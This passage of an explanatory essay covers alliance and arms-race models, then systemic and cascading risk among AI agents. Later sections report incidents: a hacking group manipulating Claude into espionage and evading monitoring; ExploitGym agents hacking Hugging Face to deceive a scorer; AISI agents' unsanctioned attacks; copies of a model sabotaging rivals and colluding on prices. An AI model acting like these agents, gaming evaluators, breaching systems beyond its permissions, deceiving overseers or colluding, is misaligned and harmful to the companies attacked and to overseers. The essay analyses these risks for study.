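for any three states i, j and k, where M is a state's strength. If all states are equally strong, γ must be at least 2. If three states have strengths of 10, 6 and 2, it must be at least 8, so that the weakest can hold off the other two.

Adding up pairs can give the wrong answer when states form alliances. If three states are equally strong and γ is 1.5, no state can conquer another on its own, so each pair looks safe. But two of the states can ally and conquer the third, because their combined strength is 2 times its own, which is more than 1.5. An alliance with one of the attackers would not save the third state, since that ally could still join the attack.

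In another example from Jackson and Nei, five states form a ring, each allied with the two next to it. One new alliance across the ring can bring four states together against the fifth, and those four include both of the fifth state's allies. To be safe, the fifth state would have to be able to hold off all four alone, but then it wouldn't need its allies and would drop them.

Trade can make alliances last, because a state then has a reason to keep partners that it doesn't need for defence. It may also lose more by destroying a partner than it would gain. Suppose all states are alike, each does best with d trading partners, and half the spoils of conquering a partner are worth no more than trading with it. Jackson and Nei show that any network in which every state has d partners is then stable if

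γ ≥ (d + 1) / (d − 1)

With three partners each, defence still needs a twofold advantage, but with ten partners an advantage of 1.22 is enough.

The historical record fits this fairly well. Countries had 2.5 alliances on average from 1816 to 1950 and 10.5 from 1951 to 2003. An alliance had about a 70% chance of surviving another five years in the earlier period and a 95% chance in the later one. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960, while trade grew rapidly. But nuclear weapons, democracy and wealth spread in the same decades, and Jackson and Nei acknowledge that the figures don't prove causation. They also found that neighbouring countries that trade more with each other are less likely to start a war with each other, but the result is not statistically significant once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair.

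The theorem also depends on who can attack together. Jackson and Nei consider a version with equal states in which attackers must all be allied with one another, while defenders need only be allied with the target. In that version, no network is stable if γ is at least 1 but below 2. If offence has the advantage and there are enough states, however, stable networks of alliances exist because every state has a strong reason to keep its allies. This result agrees with Christensen and Snyder's view that a perceived offensive advantage holds alliances together, and it implies that a slight defensive advantage is the least stable condition. The version probably describes few real wars, since attackers in the wars Jackson and Nei studied were usually not all allied with one another.

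### Arms, and what a third state would change

Jackson and Nei take each state's strength as given, but states choose how much to arm. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe modelled this choice for two identical states in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They found that, in this model, states are best off when defence has a large advantage, worse off when offence has a large advantage, and worst off when neither offence nor defence has much of one.

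The model uses the contest success function given earlier, but with k replaced by 1/m, so a higher m favours the attacker. Each state decides how much to arm, then whether to attack. If neither attacks, they face the same choices in the next period. A war permanently eliminates the loser, and the winner never has to arm again.

Suppose each state has resources of 1 per period and values each period half as much as the one before. The issues in dispute are worth 0.2, which the states share equally in peace. The winner of a war gets all of that and also rules the loser's territory, which is worth 0.5 per period, but the war costs it 0.05 per period. If both states attack, a coin flip decides which of them gets the attacker's advantage. As printed, the formula for this case gives chances that don't add up to one, so these figures use a corrected version:

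| Offensive advantage (m) | Outcome | Share of resources spent on arms | Average value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 0.6% | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 4% | 2.12 |
| 1 | Peace | 20% | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | War | 43% | 1.47 |
| 5 | War | 25% | 1.65 |
| 20 | War | 8% | 1.82 |

As attack gets easier (as m rises), states must spend more on arms to deter each other. Above an m of 1, no amount of arms makes peace more attractive than attack. But as m rises further, the outcome of a war depends less on who has more arms and more on who attacks, so both states spend less. At an m of 20, war is slightly better on average than the heavily armed peace at an m of 1.

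Bressler and colleagues add that wars are shorter when offence is strong. In their last version, each military operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, which means another operation. A war then takes 11 operations on average at an m of 0.1, two at an m of 1, and 1.1 at an m of 10. (The draft prints the resulting formula for the cost of war upside down, which would make wars dearer as offence gets stronger.)

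The averages hide the gap between winner and loser. At an m of 20, the winner gets 2.72 and the loser, which no longer exists as a state, gets 0.92. In the example, if the war reduced what the winner gets by more than 0.35 per period, attacking would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain. Bressler and colleagues think that nuclear weapons may put many of today's countries in this position, whatever happens to the offence-defence balance.

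The model leaves out third states, and much of the case for a strong offence depends on their absence. War is attractive partly because the winner can disarm. Suppose instead that a third state survives and the winner has to keep spending 0.2 per period on arms. If everything else stays the same, peace now lasts until m reaches 1.5 and is worth at least 1.90 to each state. War is worth less than 1.80 on average, however strong the offence, so a decisive war no longer has an advantage over a costly peace.

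Bressler and colleagues give the example of Toyotomi Hideyoshi, whose siege cannons helped him unify Japan by 1590 and end more than a century of civil war. Defeating every rival in Japan did not remove the reasons to keep an army or to use it. Hideyoshi was left with a huge, expensive and idle army, and in 1592 he sent it to invade Korea, where it fought both the Koreans and the Chinese. The paper reports that the war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

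A third state may deter two others from fighting, because a war that exhausts them both would leave it relatively stronger. It may instead make war more likely by joining an attack that one of them would not have tried alone. Which effect is larger depends on who would ally with whom, and a two-state model can't represent alliances.

### More rivals for the same prize

The number of rivals matters even without alliances. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked when rivals with no authority above them can go on both producing and fighting. He called this arrangement anarchy, as distinct from chaos, and argued that it can form a stable system. His examples include rival states, Prohibition-era Chicago gangs, and elephant seals.

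Stability requires two conditions. The rivals' incomes must stay above the minimum they need to survive, and fighting must not be too decisive. Decisiveness is the exponent s in another common contest formula, where a and d are again what the two sides spend:

p = aˢ / (aˢ + dˢ)

Decisiveness, s, measures how much a lead in spending raises a side's chance of winning. If one side spends 60 and the other 40, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time when s is 1, and 77% when it is 3. This is separate from the offence-defence balance, which measures how much it helps to be the attacker or the defender. In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy breaks down if s is above 1.

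Extra rivals make the income condition harder to meet. In a standard contest with s = 1, which is simpler than Hirshleifer's model, two rivals competing for a prize worth 900 each spend 225 and keep 225 on average. With three rivals, each spends 200 and keeps 100, and with ten, each spends 81 and keeps 9. If a rival needs 150 to survive, the prize can support two rivals but not three, even though the technology of fighting has not changed.

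*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) is less pessimistic. It replaces Hirshleifer's unitary contestants with groups whose members each decide how much to contribute. In this model, fighting and production can coexist even when the decisiveness parameter s is above 1, though high decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset. This suggests that free riding, which helped Hitler in the 1930s, may also keep rival groups from spending everything on fighting.

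More rivals can also reduce the value of what they are fighting over. The Pearson Institute's *Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita in which armed gangs compete for customers as well as territory. More gangs mean more competition and lower profits, so each piece of territory is less worth fighting for. Fights become more frequent but less intense. Whether extra rivals increase total harm therefore depends on whether the value of what they are fighting over is fixed.

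### Rivals with very capable AI

These theories need several changes before they fit rivals armed with AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to observe. The leaders of 1914 could count divisions and railway lines, and they still misjudged the balance. An AI model is a file on a server, and its owner may not know everything it can do. If Christensen and Snyder are right that beliefs about the balance drive alliances, this uncertainty could lead governments either to tie themselves too closely to their allies or to rely too much on others to resist a threat. Some governments might make the first error while others make the second, because they disagree about whether offence or defence has the advantage. Christensen and Snyder's cases don't cover that situation.

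Firms also have these capabilities and can sell them to several rival states. This could discourage war, as trade does in Jackson and Nei's model, since a state that attacked its supplier's country might lose access to the best AI. The effect would be weaker for open-weight models, because a state that has already downloaded one keeps it whatever happens to the developer. A government might also consider a leading firm so important that it would go to war if the firm were attacked, much as Germany felt it had to preserve Austria-Hungary.

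Having more capable rivals also weakens deterrence by making it harder to know who attacked. Suppose a state spends 5 on an attack that has a 50% chance of gaining it 100, so the attack is worth 45 on average before any punishment. If the attacker would lose 200 from retaliation, the chance of being punished must exceed 22.5% to deter the attack. A state with one capable rival knows whom to blame. With four equally likely suspects and no other evidence, it picks the right one 25% of the time, which is just enough to deter an attack. With five, the chance falls to 20%, and attacking is worthwhile on average. Retaliating against all five would restore deterrence but would mean attacking four innocent states.

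In the past, investigators could also hope for a leak. If an operation needs 50 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance of a leak is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know about the operation, the chance falls to 6%.

These difficulties affect a debate about whether a world with several very capable AIs could be safe, even if each one reliably did what its operators intended. One argument is that such a world could not be safe if offence dominates. Defenders have to obey the law, so they cannot break into other people's computers or take their money, as an attacker can. An attacker also needs only one way to win. For example, if an engineered disease alone is enough to defeat everyone else, their excellent computer security will not help them.

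The claim about the law is only partly convincing. Lawful defenders can openly raise money, hire people and call on the police and the army, and governments can give their own AI wider powers. The claim about a single route is true almost by definition, but it matters only if such a route exists. Engineered disease is probably the most plausible candidate. Anyone making this argument also has to explain why an attacker would use a disease that might kill them too. The risk depends heavily on the number of actors. If each has a 1% chance per decade of attempting something ruinous, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within a decade is about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred.

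On a more hopeful view, power can stay spread among many actors without a world government, as long as defence dominates or attacking is against each actor's own interest. Detection could deter attackers even where offence is strong, especially if bigger attacks are easier to trace.

One objection is that deterrence works only on actors who weigh the consequences, and some act out of spite or misjudge their chances. Another is that the victim might not survive, find the attacker or be able to strike back. An actor with a sufficiently capable AI might hide factories and weapons underground or in space, and attack only when it no longer feared retaliation. The risk depends largely on how quickly one actor could pull ahead. If rivals stay within a few months of one another, as the developers of open-weight and closed models were in late 2026, it would be hard to build such a hidden advantage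 before others could do the same.

The alternative condition, that defence dominates, is demanding. On Jackson and Nei's result, without something like trade to hold alliances together, each actor must be able to withstand any two others at once, not just each of them alone. Even the weakest must therefore be able to withstand the two strongest. Weak actors who cannot do this need allies, but potential allies who believe that defence dominates may see no reason to help.

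## Systemic risk from shared weaknesses and spreading failures

Systemic risk is the risk that a large part of a system fails at once. This could happen even if every firm and state could withstand its own attackers. One source is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a weakness. The other is a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one system to others connected to it. Separate losses are not systemic, even if their total is large, because the rest of society keeps working and can help the victims recover.

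### The same average, a different danger

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a breach in any year, so that ten are breached on average. If the breaches are independent, more than 20 firms are breached in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms instead depend on one component, and a breach of that component is a breach of every firm, the average is still ten a year, but no firm is breached in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 are breached in the other.

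Economists can express the difference as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of years. This is about 17 firms when breaches are independent and 200 with the shared component, because all 1,000 firms are breached in 1% of years, which is a fifth of the worst 5%.

The average harm may differ too. Suppose specialists can rebuild 20 firms a month, one after another. If ten firms are breached on the same day, they lose less than three months of business between them. If 1,000 firms are breached on the same day, the last one waits more than four years, and together they lose about 25,000 months. If that happens once a century, the average loss is 250 months a year, roughly 90 times the loss when ten firms are breached every year. Adding up the results for each pair of attacker and defender gives the right number of breaches in both cases, but it misses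 the difference in harm unless the loss in each pair depends on how many other firms are down.

### How failures coincide and how they spread

Correlated failures can happen without an attacker. A software maker can send a faulty update to every customer, or a developer can change an AI model in a way that makes the agents of thousands of firms start making the same mistake. Attackers can also cause correlated failures without coordinating. If many of them find the same flaw with the same tools, as the Linux developers describe, each may attack only one firm and the firms will still fail together.

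A cascade needs only one initial failure and connections that pass it on. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) cites research which found that damage from the NotPetya malware spread from firm to firm along supply chains. Ordinary behaviour can also escalate when systems react to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million.

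The textbook example comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which lists seven risk factors, meaning mechanisms through which groups of AI agents can fail. Most of them operate largely regardless of what the agents want. Four bear directly on systemic risk:

- Network effects, in which a small change in who is connected to whom causes a dramatic change in how the whole system behaves.
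- Destabilising dynamics, in which agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops, as the pricing programs did.
- Selection pressures, in which competition and repeated deployment favour undesirable behaviour. For example, firms might drop a slow safety check because their rivals have done so.
- Multi-agent security, which covers weaknesses and attacks that exist only because agents interact.

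The other three are information asymmetries, difficulties with commitment and trust, and emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues stress that the categories overlap. A conflict might begin because one agent knows something another doesn't, escalate through feedback, and continue because neither side can make a promise the other believes. Most of these dynamics had not yet emerged when the report came out in February 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*.

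Correlated failure and cascades have different remedies. Using different software reduces correlated failure, while cutting connections stops cascades. Some events call for both, such as the spread of a computer worm, which travels along connections but infects only machines that have the flaw it uses.

### A model of many agents in one financial system

Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve model both mechanisms for a large group of AI agents, such as the trading or payment agents of many banks. In the basic version, each agent's own losses average 0.15 in arbitrary units. A shared shock, such as a bad model update, has a 3% chance of occurring and adds a loss of 1 for every agent, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18.

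As the number of agents grows, their separate losses average out but the shared one does not. Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases, again per agent, settles at

0.15 + 1 × 0.03/0.05 = 0.75

however many agents there are. Without the shared shock it would fall towards 0.15. A bank regulator who checked each agent separately would see an expected loss of 0.18 and could easily miss the danger.

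Cascades depend on how many others each compromised agent infects on average, a number called the branching ratio, β. If β is 1 or less, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and it reaches a share S of all agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An outbreak reaches 31% of the agents when β is 1.2, 64% when it is 1.6 and 80% when it is 2. If the agents are divided into 16 isolated segments, an outbreak at β = 2 that starts in one segment reaches only 5% of all agents, but an attacker who gets into all 16 segments can still reach 80%.

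Agents can also spread harm through persuasion. A compromised agent may convince another that a forbidden payment has been approved, and the second agent then makes the payment with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through technical connections and persuades another 0.4. Nagaraj and Lee add the two to get a β of 1.2, so a network that looks safe to a team checking only technical connections could lose 31% of its agents. Adding the rates is correct only if a persuaded agent can also spread the technical infection. If it can spread only the persuasion, a large outbreak requires one of the two rates to exceed 1 by itself, and this network is safe because neither does.

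Agents that share no software may still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. In an example where every agent runs on a different model, such copying alone raises expected shortfall to 0.29, compared with an average loss of 0.17. The evidence that agents copy one another is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee describe experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. But some models began to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit, and nobody has tested whether stress makes them more likely to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

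### Why better detection may not prevent the worst losses

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that AI used for detection and response reduces ordinary, reversible losses but not irreversible losses that hit the whole system. They argue that offence keeps the advantage in causing these irreversible losses, and that AI helps the defence against them only when used for prevention, such as finding and removing dangerous permissions before anyone can misuse them.

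Their argument starts from timing. Some actions are complete the moment they happen, such as a trade that has gone through or a payment that nobody can recall. If catastrophes of this kind arrive at a rate of Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 2% a year, the probability of at least one such event over ten years is 18%. A monitor that responds after the event does not change this probability, however quickly it responds. Removing the agent's ability to make such payments lowers it by reducing Λ.

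Deliberate attackers add to the risk. A shared component becomes a more valuable target as more agents depend on it, while the cost of attacking it stays the same. In one example, a criminal who wants money prefers to attack the shared component once it has 36 users, and a saboteur who cares little about cost prefers to once it has five. If attackers also try harder as the target's value grows, adding agents increases the risk per agent. In another of the model's examples, expected shortfall is 0.16 with one agent, 0.75 with 60 and 1.15 with 100.

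Detection can also redirect attackers. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defender can monitor and one the defender cannot. They assume the irreversible harm comes through the unmonitored route. When the defender spends nothing on detection, the attacker puts 14% of its effort into the unmonitored route. At the highest level of spending in their example, the attacker puts almost all of its effort there, and harm through that route rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

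### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Nagaraj and Lee chose these figures to illustrate the mechanisms. None is an estimate for a real market, so they provide little evidence of how large the risk is. Some of the conclusions also change when the assumptions do.

The claim about timing is true almost by definition, because irreversible actions take no time in the model. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the claim weakens once there is a delay between starting an action and completing it. In one of their examples, a monitor that checks a trading agent ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect a violation that would take 20 seconds to breach a limit, so it can prevent the breach. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds would need about 17 minutes, which is too late. Neither monitor could stop an instant trade, but a one-minute hold on large trades would give the faster one time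 to act.

Nagaraj and Lee classify such a hold as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But a hold stops nothing unless someone checks the trade while it waits. Prevention here depends on detection, so the two are less distinct than the theorem suggests.

The redirection result depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort. Even then, detection does more good than the figures for the unmonitored route imply, because total harm through both routes falls from about 1.08 to 0.40 as detection spending rises. Detection makes things worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm counts for more than about 3.7 units of reversible harm. That may well be true of a corrupted payment ledger, but it is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the model.

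If attackers can buy as much effort as they find worthwhile at a constant price, closing the monitored route does not redirect their effort to the unmonitored one. They already put as much effort into the unmonitored route as is worthwhile, so they have no reason to add more. Cheap AI labour brings attackers closer to this case, for the same reason that it weakens displacement between firms. The irreversible harm may start out greater, but better detection would no longer increase it.

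Nagaraj and Lee also compare costs over time. They assume that detection has to keep pace with attackers, whose capability grows at a rate g, while deleting a dangerous permission costs the same however capable attackers become. With future costs discounted at 10% a year, the cost of detection in their example is

0.5 / (0.10 − g)

This cost is 5 when attackers don't improve and 8 when they improve by 3.75% a year, and it grows without limit as the rate of improvement, g, approaches 10%. Deletion costs 2 at every rate. But the formula assumes that the price of a unit of detection stays constant. If AI made detection cheaper as fast as it made attackers more capable, the cost would stay at 5.

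Prevention may also have to keep pace with attackers. A deleted permission stays deleted, but more capable attackers may find new ways to do irreversible damage. Nagaraj and Lee show that when this happens, the cost advantage of gradual prevention over detection approaches a limit instead of growing forever. Prevention might even cost more than detection, depending on the price of each and how quickly new dangers appear.

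The model is also hard to test against history. Most attackers want money and avoid targets that would provoke a government, so Nagaraj and Lee argue that we can learn little about rare saboteurs from records of past incidents. They are probably right, but then many years without a systemic attack would hardly count against their theory.

The conclusion that survives best is a modest one. Where an action is both instant and irreversible, a bank should limit which agents can take it or slow it down, because no amount of monitoring afterwards will undo it. The stronger claim, that detection spending makes the worst losses more likely, needs an attacker whose effort is scarce. (The model also predicts that firms will spend too little on prevention, for much the same reason as Kunreuther and Heal's airlines.)

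### An outbreak in a simulated laboratory

There is some experimental evidence about harm that spreads by persuasion. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven cooperating AI agents. One agent received malicious instructions, which could then pass from agent to agent and lead to an explosion.

The researchers tried two "vaccines", false memories placed in the agents before the test. In the passive version, an agent remembers receiving a malicious instruction and safely refusing it. In the active version, it also remembers warning the others. According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, the laboratory had an explosion in 23.3% of cases with no defence, 16.7% with the passive vaccine and 10.0% with the active one.

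A defence like this could also make agents refuse harmless requests, so the researchers measured how often the agents accepted unusual but harmless ones. They accepted 87.1% without a defence and about 87.5% with either vaccine. Peigné and colleagues still found that the defences they tested, which included general safety instructions, tended to reduce the agents' ability to work together. The instructions probably account for most of that reduction.

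The experiment shows that malicious instructions can spread through several agents and that a defence that needs few resources can slow them. This result can't be extrapolated to thousands of agents, because the effect of a defence depends on how close the network is to the threshold. A vaccine that cut the branching ratio by a sixth, from 1.2 to 1, would prevent large outbreaks. The same proportional cut from 3 to 2.5 would reduce the share of agents affected only from 94% to 89%.

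Results from one laboratory also cannot be assumed to hold for other arrangements of agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports tests of six models with varied agent roles, memory and connections. The same model could refuse a harmful task in one arrangement and carry it out in another, and the pattern of connections that was safest in one setting was the riskiest in another. The vaccine tests also did not measure correlated failure, because the harm began with one compromised agent rather than a fault in all seven. An attacker who knew about the vaccines might also write instructions that looked nothing like those the agents remembered.

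### What diversity buys and what it costs

The obvious remedy for a shared weakness is for firms to use different components. Suppose the 1,000 firms divide themselves equally among ten components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year. Failures still affect an average of ten firms a year, but the chance that all 1,000 are affected in the same year becomes negligible. The chance of at least one component failure rises from 1% to almost 10%, but each failure now affects only 100 firms. Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of years drops from 200 firms to about 109.

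Whether this is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous victims. If specialists can rebuild 20 firms a month, 100 firms that fail together lose about 250 months of business in total. One of the ten components fails every ten years on average, so the average loss is about 25 months of business a year, compared with 250 when everyone shares a component. The ten components would have to be roughly ten times as likely to fail before diversity stopped reducing the average loss. If each victim's loss were the same however many others had failed, diversity would not reduce the average loss, and avoiding a catastrophe would be the only reason to accept any extra cost.

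Those extra costs can be large. Ten makers have to find and repair flaws in ten products, and small makers may have less money and skill for this work than a single large maker. A firm that runs several products also needs staff who understand them all and can patch each one promptly, which many trailing organisations struggle to do even for one product.

Running many different products may make a single firm more likely to suffer a breach. If any one of ten products gives an intruder access to the whole network, and each has a 1% chance of being breached, the firm's risk is almost 10%. It is usually better for different firms to choose different products than for each firm to run many, unless the products inside a firm back one another up or are separated by effective barriers.

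Even a little diversity among AI models can stop a cascade. Suppose β is 2 and an attack works on only one type of model. If three types are equally common and randomly mixed, each compromised agent infects 0.67 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Diversity may be less effective against persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a technical attack targets a particular program, whereas a false story about an urgent payment targets a task and may work on any model that does it.

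Diversity also makes each component a less attractive target. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, 100 users of one component are enough to attract a profit-seeking criminal, but dividing them among three components leaves about 33 on each, just below the threshold of 36. The saboteur would still attack unless the users were divided among at least 22 components. If smaller makers protected their components less well, the thresholds would fall, reducing the benefit of diversity.

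Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee any of these benefits, because products with different names may use the same open-source library, cloud provider or AI model. Monitors can have the same problem. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors are only as effective as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above about 3.3. Even different AI models may share blind spots, as they did in the HoF-Bench tests. A bank that wants diverse monitors should therefore compare what they miss before it pays for several.

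## When a group of AI agents counts as one actor

Copies of a single AI model have the same blind spots and much the same strengths. Whether a thousand copies attacking one company count as one attacker or a thousand depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst estimating the chance of a break-in needs to know how different the copies' attempts are and whether they share what they learn, while a government trying to prevent the next attack needs to know who wanted this one. In three incidents of 2025 and 2026, these questions had different answers.

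### How the count changes the odds

Suppose an attack requires five separate discoveries, and each copy has a 1% chance of making any one of them. The odds for a thousand copies depend on how they work:

| How the copies work | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| All try exactly the same things | 1 in 10 billion |
| Try different things, each working alone | 1 in 10 million |
| Try different things and pool their discoveries | 99.98% |

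Suppose an attack requires five discoveries and a thousand copies of an AI attempt it. If the copies all behave identically, they are no more likely to succeed than one copy. If they work alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is about a thousand times higher, but they will still almost certainly fail, because one copy has to make all five discoveries itself. If they pool their results, they succeed as long as each discovery is made by at least one copy. The formula for many independent attackers assumes that the copies work alone, so it leaves out nearly all of the danger from copies that pool their results.

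Intent matters less to a company under attack than to anyone trying to prevent the attack. The threat of arrest may be enough to stop one person who runs a thousand copies of an AI agent, but it has to deter all thousand criminals if each runs one copy. It doesn't work when agents attack without any person wanting them to, because there is nobody to threaten.

### One hacking group with many agents

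Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the Chinese state sponsored the group. By posing as a security firm running defensive tests, the group got Anthropic's model, Claude, to carry out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

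Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation explains that the group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide harmful work into innocent-looking tasks, which it then gave to other Claude agents. The agents worked towards a purpose set by the people who ran them, so GTG-1002 was a single attacker in intent and responsibility. An analyst can treat the campaign as about 30 attacker-defender pairs that share one attacker, where each attack takes fewer resources. If Claude's share of the work reflects the human labour it saved, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets.

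The number of agents still mattered for Anthropic's monitoring, which missed the harm when it was spread across many small tasks. Much remains unclear to outsiders, including how much the intruders took. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not necessarily what it did elsewhere.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

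METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents found one another through a server that supplied them all with software. On 8 July one agent left a request for help on the server, and others soon replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

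Most of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they found another way to produce the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI never set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

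The attack combined discoveries by several agents. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July, and the next morning it found a way to make the company's servers disclose files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others helped extend the intrusion.

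OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used stolen or exposed credentials to get into other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Wijk and colleagues did not study how this behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far more records than people could read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. They found no sign that these agents had lied to them but could not rule it out.

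### How united the agents were

It made little difference to Hugging Face whether it faced one attacker or 700, because what one agent discovered was soon available to all of them. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

Some of those milestones required agents to risk their own tasks for the others. For example, the agents wanted to see how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. So some agents left behind small programs that would report back to the message board, although a mistake could make those agents fail their tasks and they would never see the result. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after others pressed it.

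The agents also had something like managers. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active. Recipients often passed work on, and of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

The group was also quite disorderly. Agents ignored requests to wait, overwrote one another's work and accidentally impersonated one another. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

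Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because they had the same problem, and relatively few because another agent had told them to.

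The agents shared knowledge almost as a single actor would, but their command was much less unified. A defender who treated them as 700 independent hackers would have badly underestimated them. The defender also could not safely have assumed that the group would collapse without its commander, PHASEONE[big], which played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face after other coordinators took over.

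### The British tests

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

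Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the gravest of these was an attempt by one agent to slip harmful code into open-source software. The agent used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. AISI's report, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, described "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and a severity that AISI had not anticipated.

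It is unclear how many separate attackers were involved. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the 19 actions came from only 10 of the 122 runs. If the actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have affected about 18. Some runs were therefore much more prone to this behaviour than others, partly because most of it came from one model. Even the ten runs were not fully separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that Mythos 5 agents coordinated through public code repositories with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

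It is unclear how much this coordination contributed to the attempted attacks. Because the filters were disabled, the results are also a poor guide to how often these models would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Copies that fight and copies that agree

None of these incidents had a control group, so experiments are more useful for finding out what a group adds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment showing that a shared model is a poor guide to whether agents are on the same side. Three copies of a model each had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and nobody told them about one another.

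Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several models. All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end in most runs.

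Copies can also behave as one actor when they are supposed to compete. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they were given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without a direct channel, by watching a public list.

Sometimes the agents caused trouble together without agreeing to. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. To the operator of such a system, this would look like a deliberate attempt to overload it.

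The table of odds above assumes that agents pool their discoveries perfectly, but they often don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts divided among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. When groups chose wrongly, agents either failed to mention important facts or gave them too little weight after reaching a consensus.

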